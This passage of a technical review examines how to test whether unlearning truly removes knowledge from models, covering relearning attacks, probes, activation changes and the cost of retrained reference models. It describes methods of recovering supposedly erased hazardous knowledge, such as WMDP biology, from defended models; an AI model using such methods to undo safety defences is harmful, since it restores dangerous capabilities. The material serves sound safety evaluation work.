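A defence that obstructs fine-tuning can also make this test unreliable. If a model breaks down during relearning, its held-out accuracy will be low even if its weights still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried their attack on a model treated with RepNoise, searching a larger range of learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, it scored as well as the original model did after fine-tuning, and they think a thorough search would work against similar defences. Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef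 results make that less certain, because their model broke down at every learning rate they tried. A simple check is whether the model has learned the facts in the relearning data. If it hasn't, a low held-out score is little evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### Images that return without being shown

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied benign relearning in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. Their forget set was a group of individual photos, and most of the photos in the same class stayed in the training data.

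In the main experiment, a network learned to sort the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images, into ten classes. Siddiqui and colleagues then made it forget an atypical tenth of the airplane photos. A network retrained without those photos still recognised about half of them, because it had learned what airplanes look like from the other airplane photos. Several unlearning methods also gave an accuracy of around 50%, so they would have passed a test at this point.

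Siddiqui and colleagues next fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retained photos alone. Their accuracy on the forgotten photos rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

The retrained network had already been trained on every photo used in the attack, so the fine-tuning gave it no new information. This rules out the explanation that the unlearned networks worked out the right labels from the retained photos, because the retrained network could have done the same. The effect appeared with a wide range of unlearning methods, including circuit breaking.

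The experiment found little difference between unlearned and retrained networks on typical airplane photos. A network can usually recognise a typical photo it has never seen, so hidden knowledge of that photo adds nothing. Likewise, if the reference model can answer most questions about the forgotten facts, the test can't distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge.

How far the weights had moved during unlearning predicted which methods would resist the attack. Networks recovered easily when their weights had stayed close to the original's. Siddiqui and colleagues so designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better. TAR added no resistance to a network that had already been through unlearning.

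The evidence in the image experiments is convincing because it includes a comparison with a retrained network. A large change in the weights doesn't establish removal by itself. SpecDef, for example, moves the weights a long way while preserving the knowledge.

### Does the topic matter?

Language models show the same effect, and researchers disagree about what kind of text triggers it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. None of the texts contain the answers to the test questions.

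| Forgotten subject | High relevance | Middle relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | A description of the character | Wizards and magic in general | Lorem ipsum |
| WMDP topics | Generated text related to the forgotten material | General college biology | Lorem ipsum |
| Famous people | Films and celebrities loosely linked to them | Popular car brands | Lorem ipsum |

Hu and colleagues found that models recovered more knowledge when the retraining text was more relevant to the subject, which suggests that reminders of the subject bring the knowledge back.

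Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran these experiments and disputed the explanation. The three texts differed in length, and each model had trained for one pass through its text, so a longer text meant more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, the advantage of the relevant texts mostly disappeared. On Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum did about as well as the others.

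They then tested whether the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One relearning set contained the other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

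To measure how alike two sentences look, they used

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sentence),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. Identical sentences score 1. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

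The set with the similar form restored more of the forgotten names than the set on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none of the names even with many steps of fine-tuning, whereas questions about other authors' names restored them after a few. Names also came back after unlearning with NPO and with SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while preserving them on the retain set. The difference between the sets is more striking because the questions on the same topic often contained the forgotten names, such as one asking where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.

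Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that sentences of the same form produce similar activations, and that fine-tuning on them changes the weights in much the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten sentences would.

Deeb and Roger's attack may work so well partly because its relearning and held-out questions are all multiple-choice and share a layout, so relearning chemistry questions can undo unlearning on business questions. A defence could therefore pass a benign test on ordinary prose but fail on quiz questions about another subject. A tester who wants a strong benign attack should match the form of the held-out questions.

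The form of the fine-tuning data isn't the only thing that matters. When Xu and colleagues compared fine-tuning sets of equal size, the forgotten data restored performance faster than retained or unrelated data did. O'Brien and colleagues also undid circuit breaking by fine-tuning on WikiText, which isn't in exam format.

Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the questions to be forgotten in many different forms before unlearning. This reduced benign relearning and made unlearning faster. But a model could resist benign relearning and still have hidden knowledge, since varied wording may block only one way of recovering it. Deeb and Roger had already rewritten each fact as several different sentences, and the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was still at least 88%.

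Fazel and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues' finding that a reference model retrained without facts about the invented authors regains none of those facts under benign fine-tuning. Any names that come back in a defended model must therefore have stayed in its weights.

### Fine-tuning that reverses the erasing step

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied why training on other data can restore an erased fact. They used networks with only two layers, whose weights people can read directly. Each network learned to detect whether an input satisfied any of several rules, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The researchers then erased one rule.

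Kodama and colleagues compared three erasing methods. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, a task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the target rule and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The third was distillation, using only data that leave out the rule. The table gives the median number of passes through the fine-tuning data before the network again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased rule. They stopped fine-tuning after 60 passes.

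| Erasing method | Fine-tuning on the erased rule | Fine-tuning on the other rules | Fine-tuning on all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the direction of the weights that represented the erased rule, so the network still had most of what it needed to detect that rule. The distilled network's weights were arranged completely differently. Like the fresh student in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, it had no old knowledge to recover, so it serves as a rough substitute for a never-trained reference.

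The distilled network is an imperfect stand-in, because even training it on all the rules, including the erased one, failed to restore the erased rule. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the network had settled into an arrangement that left little room for another rule. It may therefore resist relearning partly because it is hard to teach.

To see how the knowledge returned, they compared the change in the weights from erasing with the later change from fine-tuning on unrelated rules. Between 96% and 100% of the later change's size lay along the line of the erasing change, whereas random drift would have pointed in many directions. Since the rule came back, the weights had presumably moved backwards along that line. The rules share parts of the network, so fine-tuning that improves the others can also move those parts back to where they were before erasing.

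This fits the image experiments, where the networks whose weights had changed least from the originals recovered most easily. The evidence still comes from very small networks with clean logical rules, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### When the reference recovers too

Fazel and colleagues' study of knowledge graphs is an important exception to the pattern in which the reference recovers nothing. Their reference regained some of the forgotten facts because they can be inferred from the facts that remain. A person's home city, for example, is strong evidence of their nationality.

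Their models store a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and each relation. One of the designs, TransE, treats a fact as plausible if the vector for the first entity plus the vector for the relation is close to the vector for the second entity. For "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw", adding the vector for "born in" to Curie's should give a vector close to Warsaw's. After unlearning, Fazel and colleagues kept training the models on other true facts, both old and new, as an ordinary user might when the graph grows. None of the forgotten facts were in this data.

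They measure success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. A model that always ranks it first scores 1. The measure of hidden knowledge, which they call leakage (here meaning recovery and not text that slips through a filter), is

(score after − score before, for the defended model) − (score after − score before, for the reference).

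The study credits this subtraction to Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. The table gives the results with TransE on two graphs, FB15k-237 and the larger CoDEx-L. Each percentage is the leakage divided by the knowledge that perfect forgetting would have removed, which is the original model's score minus the reference model's. GraphDPO and ZeroFisher are existing methods, and KAU is the study's own.

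| Method | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-L |
|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.044 (76%) | 0.052 (31%) |
| ZeroFisher | 0.074 (129%) | 0.108 (65%) |
| KAU | 0.022 (38%) | 0.021 (13%) |

These results come from the worst of 48 training set-ups for each method, so typical use might cause less recovery. Even so, the defended models regained far more than inference could explain. Before the extra training, the GraphDPO model for the smaller graph ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the never-trained reference model did.

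The explanation resembles that of Kodama and colleagues. To make a model forget where Curie was born, an unlearning method moves the vectors for Curie and Warsaw, which also makes the model less accurate on other facts about them. Further training restores that accuracy by moving the vectors back, which also restores the forgotten birthplace. KAU estimates this movement in advance and changes the model in directions that later training is less likely to reverse. It cut the leakage substantially but didn't eliminate it.

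Deeb and Roger limit inference by choosing facts that are hard to work out from others, but most of the knowledge that developers want to remove is connected. A model may be able to infer the answer to a question about one virus from facts about related viruses. With connected facts, only the amount by which the model outperforms the reference model is informative.

Fazel and colleagues take the difference between the two models' gains, while excess recovery compares their final scores. The two measures agree if both models start at the same score, but many defences push the unlearned model's score below the reference's. This happened in the 2026 study *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, which made an image classifier forget aquarium fish while remembering other fish. A network retrained without aquarium fish often still recognised many of them, but the study's method reduced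 accuracy on the forgotten training images to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that further training raises a defended model's accuracy from 5% to 40% and the reference's from 40% to 42%. The rise-based measure gives 33 points of hidden knowledge. The excess recovery is −2 points, because the defended model has only returned to about the level of a never-trained model. Final accuracy is the safer guide here, since the rise may show only that an exaggerated suppression has worn off. The rise-based measure can also miss knowledge that was never suppressed, because a model that starts above the reference and stays there hasn't risen.

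### When little comes back

Some unlearning methods reportedly allow very little recovery of held-out facts. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erase or Hide?* that most methods leave the neurons that support a fact intact and create new ones that work against it. Their method, SSIUU, extends gradient difference with a penalty that discourages these opposing neurons, so that unlearning has to weaken the supporting ones.

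They tested it on a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, using questions about celebrities with three answer choices each. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on 10% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. In a separate, benign attack, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten questions after each attack.

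| Method | After relearning 10% of the questions | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% |

SSIUU's apparent success needs to be compared with a baseline. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy had fallen to 33%, the level of random guessing, and then dropped the questions that the model still got right, so every model began the attack at 0%. A model that was never trained on text about these celebrities and guessed independently would get about a third of the remaining questions right.

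Compared with that, models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU clearly recovered knowledge after relearning 10% of the questions. But in the benign attack, none of the methods in the table exceeded the guessing level. Yang and colleagues interpret the benign results as recovery in most models, but the Llama scores don't show that. On Qwen 2.5, the other model they tested, gradient ascent reached 64% after the same attack, which does look like recovery.

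SSIUU's 15% is well below the guessing level, which suggests that the attack barely changed its answers. Yang and colleagues found further evidence of this when they scored each neuron's contribution to the answers before and after the attack. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 for SSIUU and 0.73 for gradient ascent. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answers may have lost the facts, or the attack may have been too weak to bring them out. The test sets may also be small, since values such as 68.42% (13 out of 19) look like fractions of small numbers.

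Yang and colleagues scored each TOFU answer by how much of the correct wording it contained. After relearning on 10% of the forgotten questions, the score rose from 18% to 32% for SSIUU, from 19% to 45% for gradient difference and from 14% to 88% for RMU. A model never trained on the forgotten questions would probably also improve with this relearning, just by learning how the answers are phrased. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a model, so it is unclear how much of SSIUU's 14-point rise is recovered knowledge.

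## Probing a model's internal activations

A probe looks for knowledge in a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a relearning test fine-tunes the model and then checks its answers. If a defended model still computes the right answer in its middle layers but doesn't output it, a probe may find the answer there.

### Training a linear probe

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, gives a typical recipe:

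1. Collect questions about the target knowledge. Pair each with a correct answer and a wrong one, preferably a wrong answer that the model itself has produced.
2. Run the model on each question and answer together. After every layer, record the activation at the last token, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a large model.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts from this list whether the answer is correct.
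4. Choose the layer whose probe does best on a second set of questions.
5. Apply that probe to a third set and average the probabilities it gives to the correct answers.

The probe at each layer computes

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe is linear because it only weights the numbers and adds them up. A more powerful classifier could do more of the work itself.

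The second set of questions is needed because a tester who probes a model with 32 layers has 32 chances of a lucky score. The third set should also cover facts that nobody could infer from those in the first, for the same reason as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* applies this idea strictly in toy networks that learn an artificial language built from rules and are then trained further with some rules left out. The probe learns to read a hidden symbol from sequences that use only the kept rules, and is tested on sequences that express the same symbols through the deleted rules. Because the probe has never seen the deleted rules, a high score must come from the network. A low score could mean either that the network has lost those rules or that it only represents them differently from the kept ones.

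### The logit lens

The logit lens reads intermediate layers without training anything. A language model's output layer turns the last activation into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary and then into probabilities. The logit lens sends the activation from an earlier layer straight to the output layer.

Given the prompt "Pac-Man came out in", an unlearned model might give 1980 a very low probability while the logit lens at layer 20 of 32 still ranks it near the top. That would suggest that the later layers suppress an answer the earlier ones still compute. The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it can't learn the answer itself. But it often reads early layers badly, because they can hold information in a form the output layer can't decode.

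*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) in effect uses a trained version of the lens. At each layer of an unlearned model, it trains a copy of the model's output layer to produce the answers to some of the forgotten questions, then tests the copy on the rest. Across several unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the copies could still recover the answers. The paper concludes that the methods mostly make the output layer insensitive to information that the earlier layers still carry.

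These decoders write whole answers, so they can find knowledge that a multiple-choice probe misses. They can also learn much more from their own training data. With 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one decoder has more than 500 million weights. It could learn the usual wording of the answers from its training questions, and some of that wording would score points on TOFU. A fair comparison is with the same kind of decoder trained on the activations of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Building that model takes little compute on TOFU.

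### What the probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem using probes trained to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then invented a control task with the same 45 possible labels, in which every word in the vocabulary got a random label and kept it wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only do well on this task by memorising each word's label.

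They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, adds that a probe with low selectivity can't establish whether the property is present.

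*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that a control task with random labels looks nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model for that task only memorises each word's label.

This objection is stronger when the target is factual knowledge. A probe for virology questions is unlikely to do well by memorising if the test facts weren't in its training data. It is more likely to succeed by using other signals in the activations, such as an answer's length or how plausible it sounds, or by using general biology that the developer meant to keep. A task with random labels doesn't measure either of these.

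A never-trained reference model provides a baseline for the probe's score. The tester trains one probe on the defended model and another on the reference, using the same questions, correct answers and choice of layers. Each model needs its own probe because separately trained models store information in different directions. Only the amount by which the defended model's score exceeds the reference's counts as evidence of hidden knowledge. The baseline is too high if the removed knowledge leaked into the reference's training data, and too low if filtering removed too much of that data.

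### Probes on unlearned models

An early use of probes on an unlearned language model had no such floor. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter novels. Lynch's team wrote 1,239 two-choice trivia questions. The wrong choice was implausible in the easy version and closer to the story in the hard version.

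On the easy questions, linear probes trained at each layer did as well on the unlearned model as on the original. On the hard ones, the unlearned model's probes did slightly worse than the original's, but still better than the original model's own answers. Another kind of probe learns without correct answers, by looking for a direction along which the two choices to a question get opposite values. These probes worked about as well on the easy questions, though unreliably from layer to layer. On the hard ones, they barely matched the models' own answers.

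The unlearned model's activations differed little from the original's on this test, but the results don't show how much of the score came from knowledge of the novels. A model that had never read them might also reject an implausible answer. The unlearned model could also answer the trivia questions almost as well as the original, so an ordinary quiz would have found the knowledge that the probes found. The model's developers had trained it not to produce Harry Potter vocabulary, and picking A or B doesn't require any.

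Yong and colleagues provide the missing baseline, but for image classifiers. They took networks that had forgotten one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new linear last layer on all the images with their original labels. For the baseline, they did the same with a network retrained without that class.

| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten class, own outputs | Accuracy on the forgotten class, linear probe |
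|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% |
| Retrained without the class | not applicable | 45.1% |

The first four rows are unlearning methods. The retrained network scores 45.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, even though it was never trained on the class. Features learned from the other nine classes evidently help to separate the tenth, and the probe learned the rest from its own training images. Without this baseline, a tester might read 45% as a sign that nearly half of the knowledge had survived. The four unlearned networks score 25 to 38 points above the retrained network, a gap large enough to suggest that they retained much of their knowledge of the class.

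Yong and colleagues call linear probing a useful sanity check that doesn't fully establish whether a network matches a retrained one. They found that the unlearning method SCRUB did best on the probe test, but its outputs showed less forgetting on larger datasets and models.

### Knowledge that never reaches the activations

A probe can only find information that the model computes while it processes the test question. Deeb and Roger point out that probes can therefore miss knowledge stored in the weights. They give the example of RMU. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that probes on RMU models score low, but other researchers later extracted the knowledge with handwritten jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger were reviewing earlier tests and didn't run probes themselves.

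RMU puts junk into the activations on hazardous text, which would explain why the probe fails. The later layers may still have weights that could produce the right answer, but with junk as input they never compute it, so the probe can't find it. A jailbreak or a short round of fine-tuning can stop the junk from appearing, and the same weights then work again.

The result would probably be different for Deeb and Roger's own stress test, in which the birthdays were stored in the first half of the layers and unlearning changed only the second half. The first half still computed the same activations, so a probe in the middle of the network should be able to read the birthdays. Whether a probe finds hidden knowledge therefore depends on where in the network the defence blocks it.

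### Changing the activations

An attacker with the weights can also change the activations while the model is running. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) did this with a model that had unlearned a group of invented authors. The researchers made a second group by shuffling the authors the model was supposed to retain, and unlearned that group from another copy of the model. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between this copy's activations and those of the model before unlearning. They then used these differences to correct the first model's activations.

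When applied in the middle and later layers, the correction restored more than half of the performance the model had lost on the English questions. It also restored some answers in other languages, especially Chinese, though it was calculated from English text alone. The calculation did not involve the forgotten authors, so the restored facts must have come from the model's weights.

A correction based on the target subject is harder to interpret, because it can teach the model something. This applies to the attack mentioned earlier, in which O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to tune changes to the prompt's activations. They changed the activations at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30, ran the search for 64 steps and repeated each attack three times.

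The attack worked on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but not in the cloze format. The multiple-choice version was the only tampering attack against which the filtered models weren't the most resistant. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better against it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on a general trick for multiple-choice exams. The attack may instead have brought out a little biology that leaked through the filter and that the harder cloze test did not detect. The first explanation is more likely, since 32 questions can hardly teach a model virology and shortcuts still work on the multiple-choice set.

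If an attack raises the score of a reference model that never learned the subject, a similar rise in a defended model isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. The tester has to run the attack on the reference too and subtract the reference's gain, or use a format, such as cloze, in which the reference gains nothing.

### Comparing whole representations

Probes look for one kind of information. Other measures ask how far unlearning has moved the model as a whole. Xu and colleagues run the original and the unlearned model on the same texts and use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. At each layer, they take the two strongest directions in the original model's activations as the axes of a plane, and mark where each model's average activation falls. Their score is

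PCA distance = average over layers of ‖p(unlearned) − p(original)‖,

where p is the position on the plane. The table shows what happened when Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, went through 100 removal requests with gradient ascent and then relearned the forgotten texts. Its accuracy on the forget set was originally 78.9%. The distances are averages over four runs.

| Learning rate of unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
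|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133 | 105 |

Accuracy after unlearning was poor in every row, but the distance separated the models that recovered from the third model, which didn't. The third model had not selectively lost the forget set, though. Its distance on the retain set was almost as large, at 121, and its accuracy there had also collapsed. In these runs, the score distinguishes a broken model from an intact one, but that doesn't establish whether an intact model has hidden knowledge.

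Models at nearly the same distance can also recover by different amounts. In the one case that seemed to achieve lasting, selective forgetting, Xu and colleagues changed only the weights that mattered most for the forget set. The distance was 11.8, close to the 11.5 in the table, but relearning raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. That relearning used half of the retain set instead of the forgotten texts, which probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues claim only that the distance predicts recovery when the relearning data and budget are fixed.

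Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare the weights' sensitivity instead of the activations. For each weight θᵢ, they compute

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂Loss/∂θᵢ)²,

which is large when a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. The structural score is the relative change in the whole list of these values:

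shift = ‖F(original) − F(unlearned)‖ ÷ ‖F(original)‖ × 100%.

They calculate the shift separately on texts from the forget set, on texts about neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and on general text from WikiText. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the shift was 7.1% on the hazardous texts, 6.0% on the neighbouring ones and 0.2% on general text. RMU therefore changed how the model processes ordinary biology and computer science almost as much as how it processes the hazardous texts.

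They then fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of this model with a fixed relearning budget and measured how much accuracy each regained on the WMDP questions.

| Type of change | Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | up to 0.08% | up to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Mostly near the target | 5, including RMU and NPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
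| Throughout the model | 3, including gradient ascent | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Across all 11 models, a larger shift on the hazardous text went with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with the least recovery at the largest distances, but the models with large distances in their study were broken, like the ones in the last row here. In models that still work, a large shift means that unlearning had an effect, which relearning can then undo.

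The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Much of it comes from the three models in the first row, which had lost almost no accuracy and so had almost none to regain. Within the second row, the shifts are all between 6.1% and 7.6%, while the recovery varies fivefold. The model with the largest shift in that row had lost only 9% of its original accuracy on the hazardous questions, so it could regain little. Ataee and Triantafillou say the score reflects structural change and doesn't prove removal.

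In their main experiments, both studies compare the defended model with the model before unlearning, rather than with a never-trained model. This measures how far the defended model has moved, but not where it should have ended up. On TOFU and the MUSE news articles, Ataee and Triantafillou found shifts close to zero for most methods. They note that this could mean the methods removed a shallow trace or removed nothing. Both benchmarks include a retrained model, and measuring its shift would help to tell which.

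Such a check would need a different measure for knowledge from pretraining. A reference trained from new random weights stores its knowledge in different directions and individual weights, so both scores could be very large even if the two models contained exactly the same knowledge. The similarity measure that Yong and colleagues used on image classifiers avoids this problem. Its score between two retrained networks shows how much difference to expect from chance alone.

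### Probing or relearning

A defended model that clearly outperforms the reference on a probe test has almost certainly kept some of the knowledge, provided the reference wasn't over-filtered. Probing doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't reteach the facts, and defences that slow fine-tuning don't affect it. SpecDef, for instance, leaves a model's computation unchanged, so a probe should find the same information as before. Probing would also be a useful test of the DETER models, whose slow relearning is hard to interpret.

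A probe score that only matches the reference's is much weaker evidence. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or, as with RMU, the model may never compute it on the test questions. Relearning is a better test in that case, because fine-tuning can reverse the treatment that blocks the computation. The RMU model relearned quickly when fine-tuned on Wikipedia biology, which revealed knowledge that the early probes had missed. Slow relearning can have causes other than removal, as explained earlier, so a developer who wants to claim removal needs the defended model to pass both tests.

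Probing takes far less compute than a fine-tuning attack. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 34 GPU-hours per run, and a proper search over learning rates multiplies that time. A probe needs one pass through the test questions, which yields the activations of every layer. If each of Lynch and colleagues' 1,239 questions is about 100 tokens long, the pass processes about 124,000 tokens, 1/2,500 of the number in the attack, and fitting the logistic regressions adds little compute. Both tests also need the reference model, and pretraining it takes far more compute than running either test.

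## What a reference costs, and cheaper stand-ins

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about their training runs to put a price on that pretraining. The usual rule for estimating it is

C = 6PD,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. With 6.86 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, the rule gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

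The measured compute was higher, at 8.32PD or 3.14 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this mostly to activation checkpointing, which saves GPU memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the multiplier from 6 to 8, which accounts for most of the difference. The usual rule would underestimate the compute for the same set-up by 28%.

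Their Nvidia H100 GPUs each averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of the advertised peak. At that speed, training one model takes 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on their cluster of 128. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $31,000.

The project's actual spending gives a higher figure. All of the pretraining was done under a $476,000 compute contract. The released models account for four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and eight annealing runs of 50 billion, equivalent to about 4.4 complete models. That is $109,000 per model, but the contract probably also paid for failed and exploratory runs. A reference of this size therefore costs roughly $30,000 to $110,000. Training one takes about 460 times as many GPU-hours as one run of the fine-tuning attack that the reference is needed for.

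Making the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, only 0.83% of the training computation. Half of those operations went to rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles to train the classifier. The weak filter, which runs no classifier on the pretraining data, added 0.61%.

The filter's share of GPU time may be much larger. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. If they reserved all 80 throughout, the run used 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU time needed to train a model. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs were probably idle for much of the run. A tester who rents a cluster by the hour should plan for the 18% unless the search can run elsewhere first. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so its share falls for larger models.

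### Larger models and more references

By the same rule, training the reference model that was missing from Lee and colleagues' experiment with Gemma would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, for 2 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens. That is almost the same as for one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, because Gemma has fewer weights but was trained on more text. This is a lot of computation for a university group, though not for the company that trained the original.

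Companies rarely publish the operation counts of their strongest models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a convenient round number for a large commercial run, although some recent models have probably used several times as many. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, 10²⁶ operations would take 50 million GPU-hours. That is three weeks on 100,000 H100s and would cost about $100 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

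One reference is seldom enough, because each fits only one subject, one filter and one training recipe. The WMDP benchmark covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a tester who wanted a weak and a strict filter for each would need six training runs. Together, these would take 94,000 GPU-hours for a model with 6.9 billion weights, or cost $600 million at 10²⁶ operations per run. The next version of the model would need a new set of references.

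A developer could save money by training a single reference model without any of the three subjects. That would be a fair comparison for a model that had been made to forget all three. But if the defended model had been made to forget only virology, the reference would be over-filtered, because it would also lack the other two subjects.

UNDO, a defence that tries to match a reference, takes 60–80% as much compute as retraining, so a developer with enough compute to run it at full strength has nearly enough to train a filtered model.

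### Sharing part of the training

A developer could save compute by copying the unfiltered model partway through pretraining and filtering only the text that the copy trains on afterward. Rathi and Radford tested something very close to this by varying when they began masking medical tokens, in models of up to 521 million weights. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective than starting at the beginning, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. Branching at that point would save at most 40% of a training run, and the reference would not truly be never-trained, because it would already have trained on a great deal of medical text.

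It looks more promising to train the filtered model first and then train a copy of it on the material that was left out. Rathi and Radford suggest this for another purpose, so that a company could offer the filtered version to the public and the full version to trusted users without pretraining twice. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, they expect a developer could put the knowledge back fairly efficiently, though it would still be expensive for an attacker. The public version would also serve as the reference for any defence applied to the full one.

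However, the full version would have learned the hazardous material late and in concentrated form, which may make it easier to remove than knowledge an ordinary model picks up gradually among everything else. This is also the main problem with invented facts, discussed below.

O'Brien and colleagues saved compute by reusing the pretraining stage of their strong-filter model for several models that differ only in their annealing data. Annealing uses one-eleventh of the tokens, so each additional version needed only about 1,400 GPU-hours. A tester can build a reference with so little compute only if the pretraining text lacks the target knowledge, so the tester has to choose knowledge that meets this condition.

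### Small models as a guide to large ones

A tester can also pretrain a small unfiltered model and a small reference, apply the defence to the unfiltered one, and assume that the relearning ratio will be similar for the large model. Rathi and Radford trained the same four kinds of model (unfiltered, document-filtered, and token-filtered with masking or removal) at six sizes, so their experiments show how well this would have worked.

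The next table estimates what one model of each size costs. It assumes 20 pretraining tokens per weight, the usual ratio for minimizing loss with a given amount of compute, and compares each size with one of O'Brien and colleagues' models using the same 6PD rule. The last column gives the learning rate that Rathi and Radford report for the fine-tuning attack.

| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Operations | Share of one 6.9-billion-weight run | Learning rate of the attack |
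|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.002% | 0.0005 |
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.007% | 0.0005 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.03% | 0.001 |
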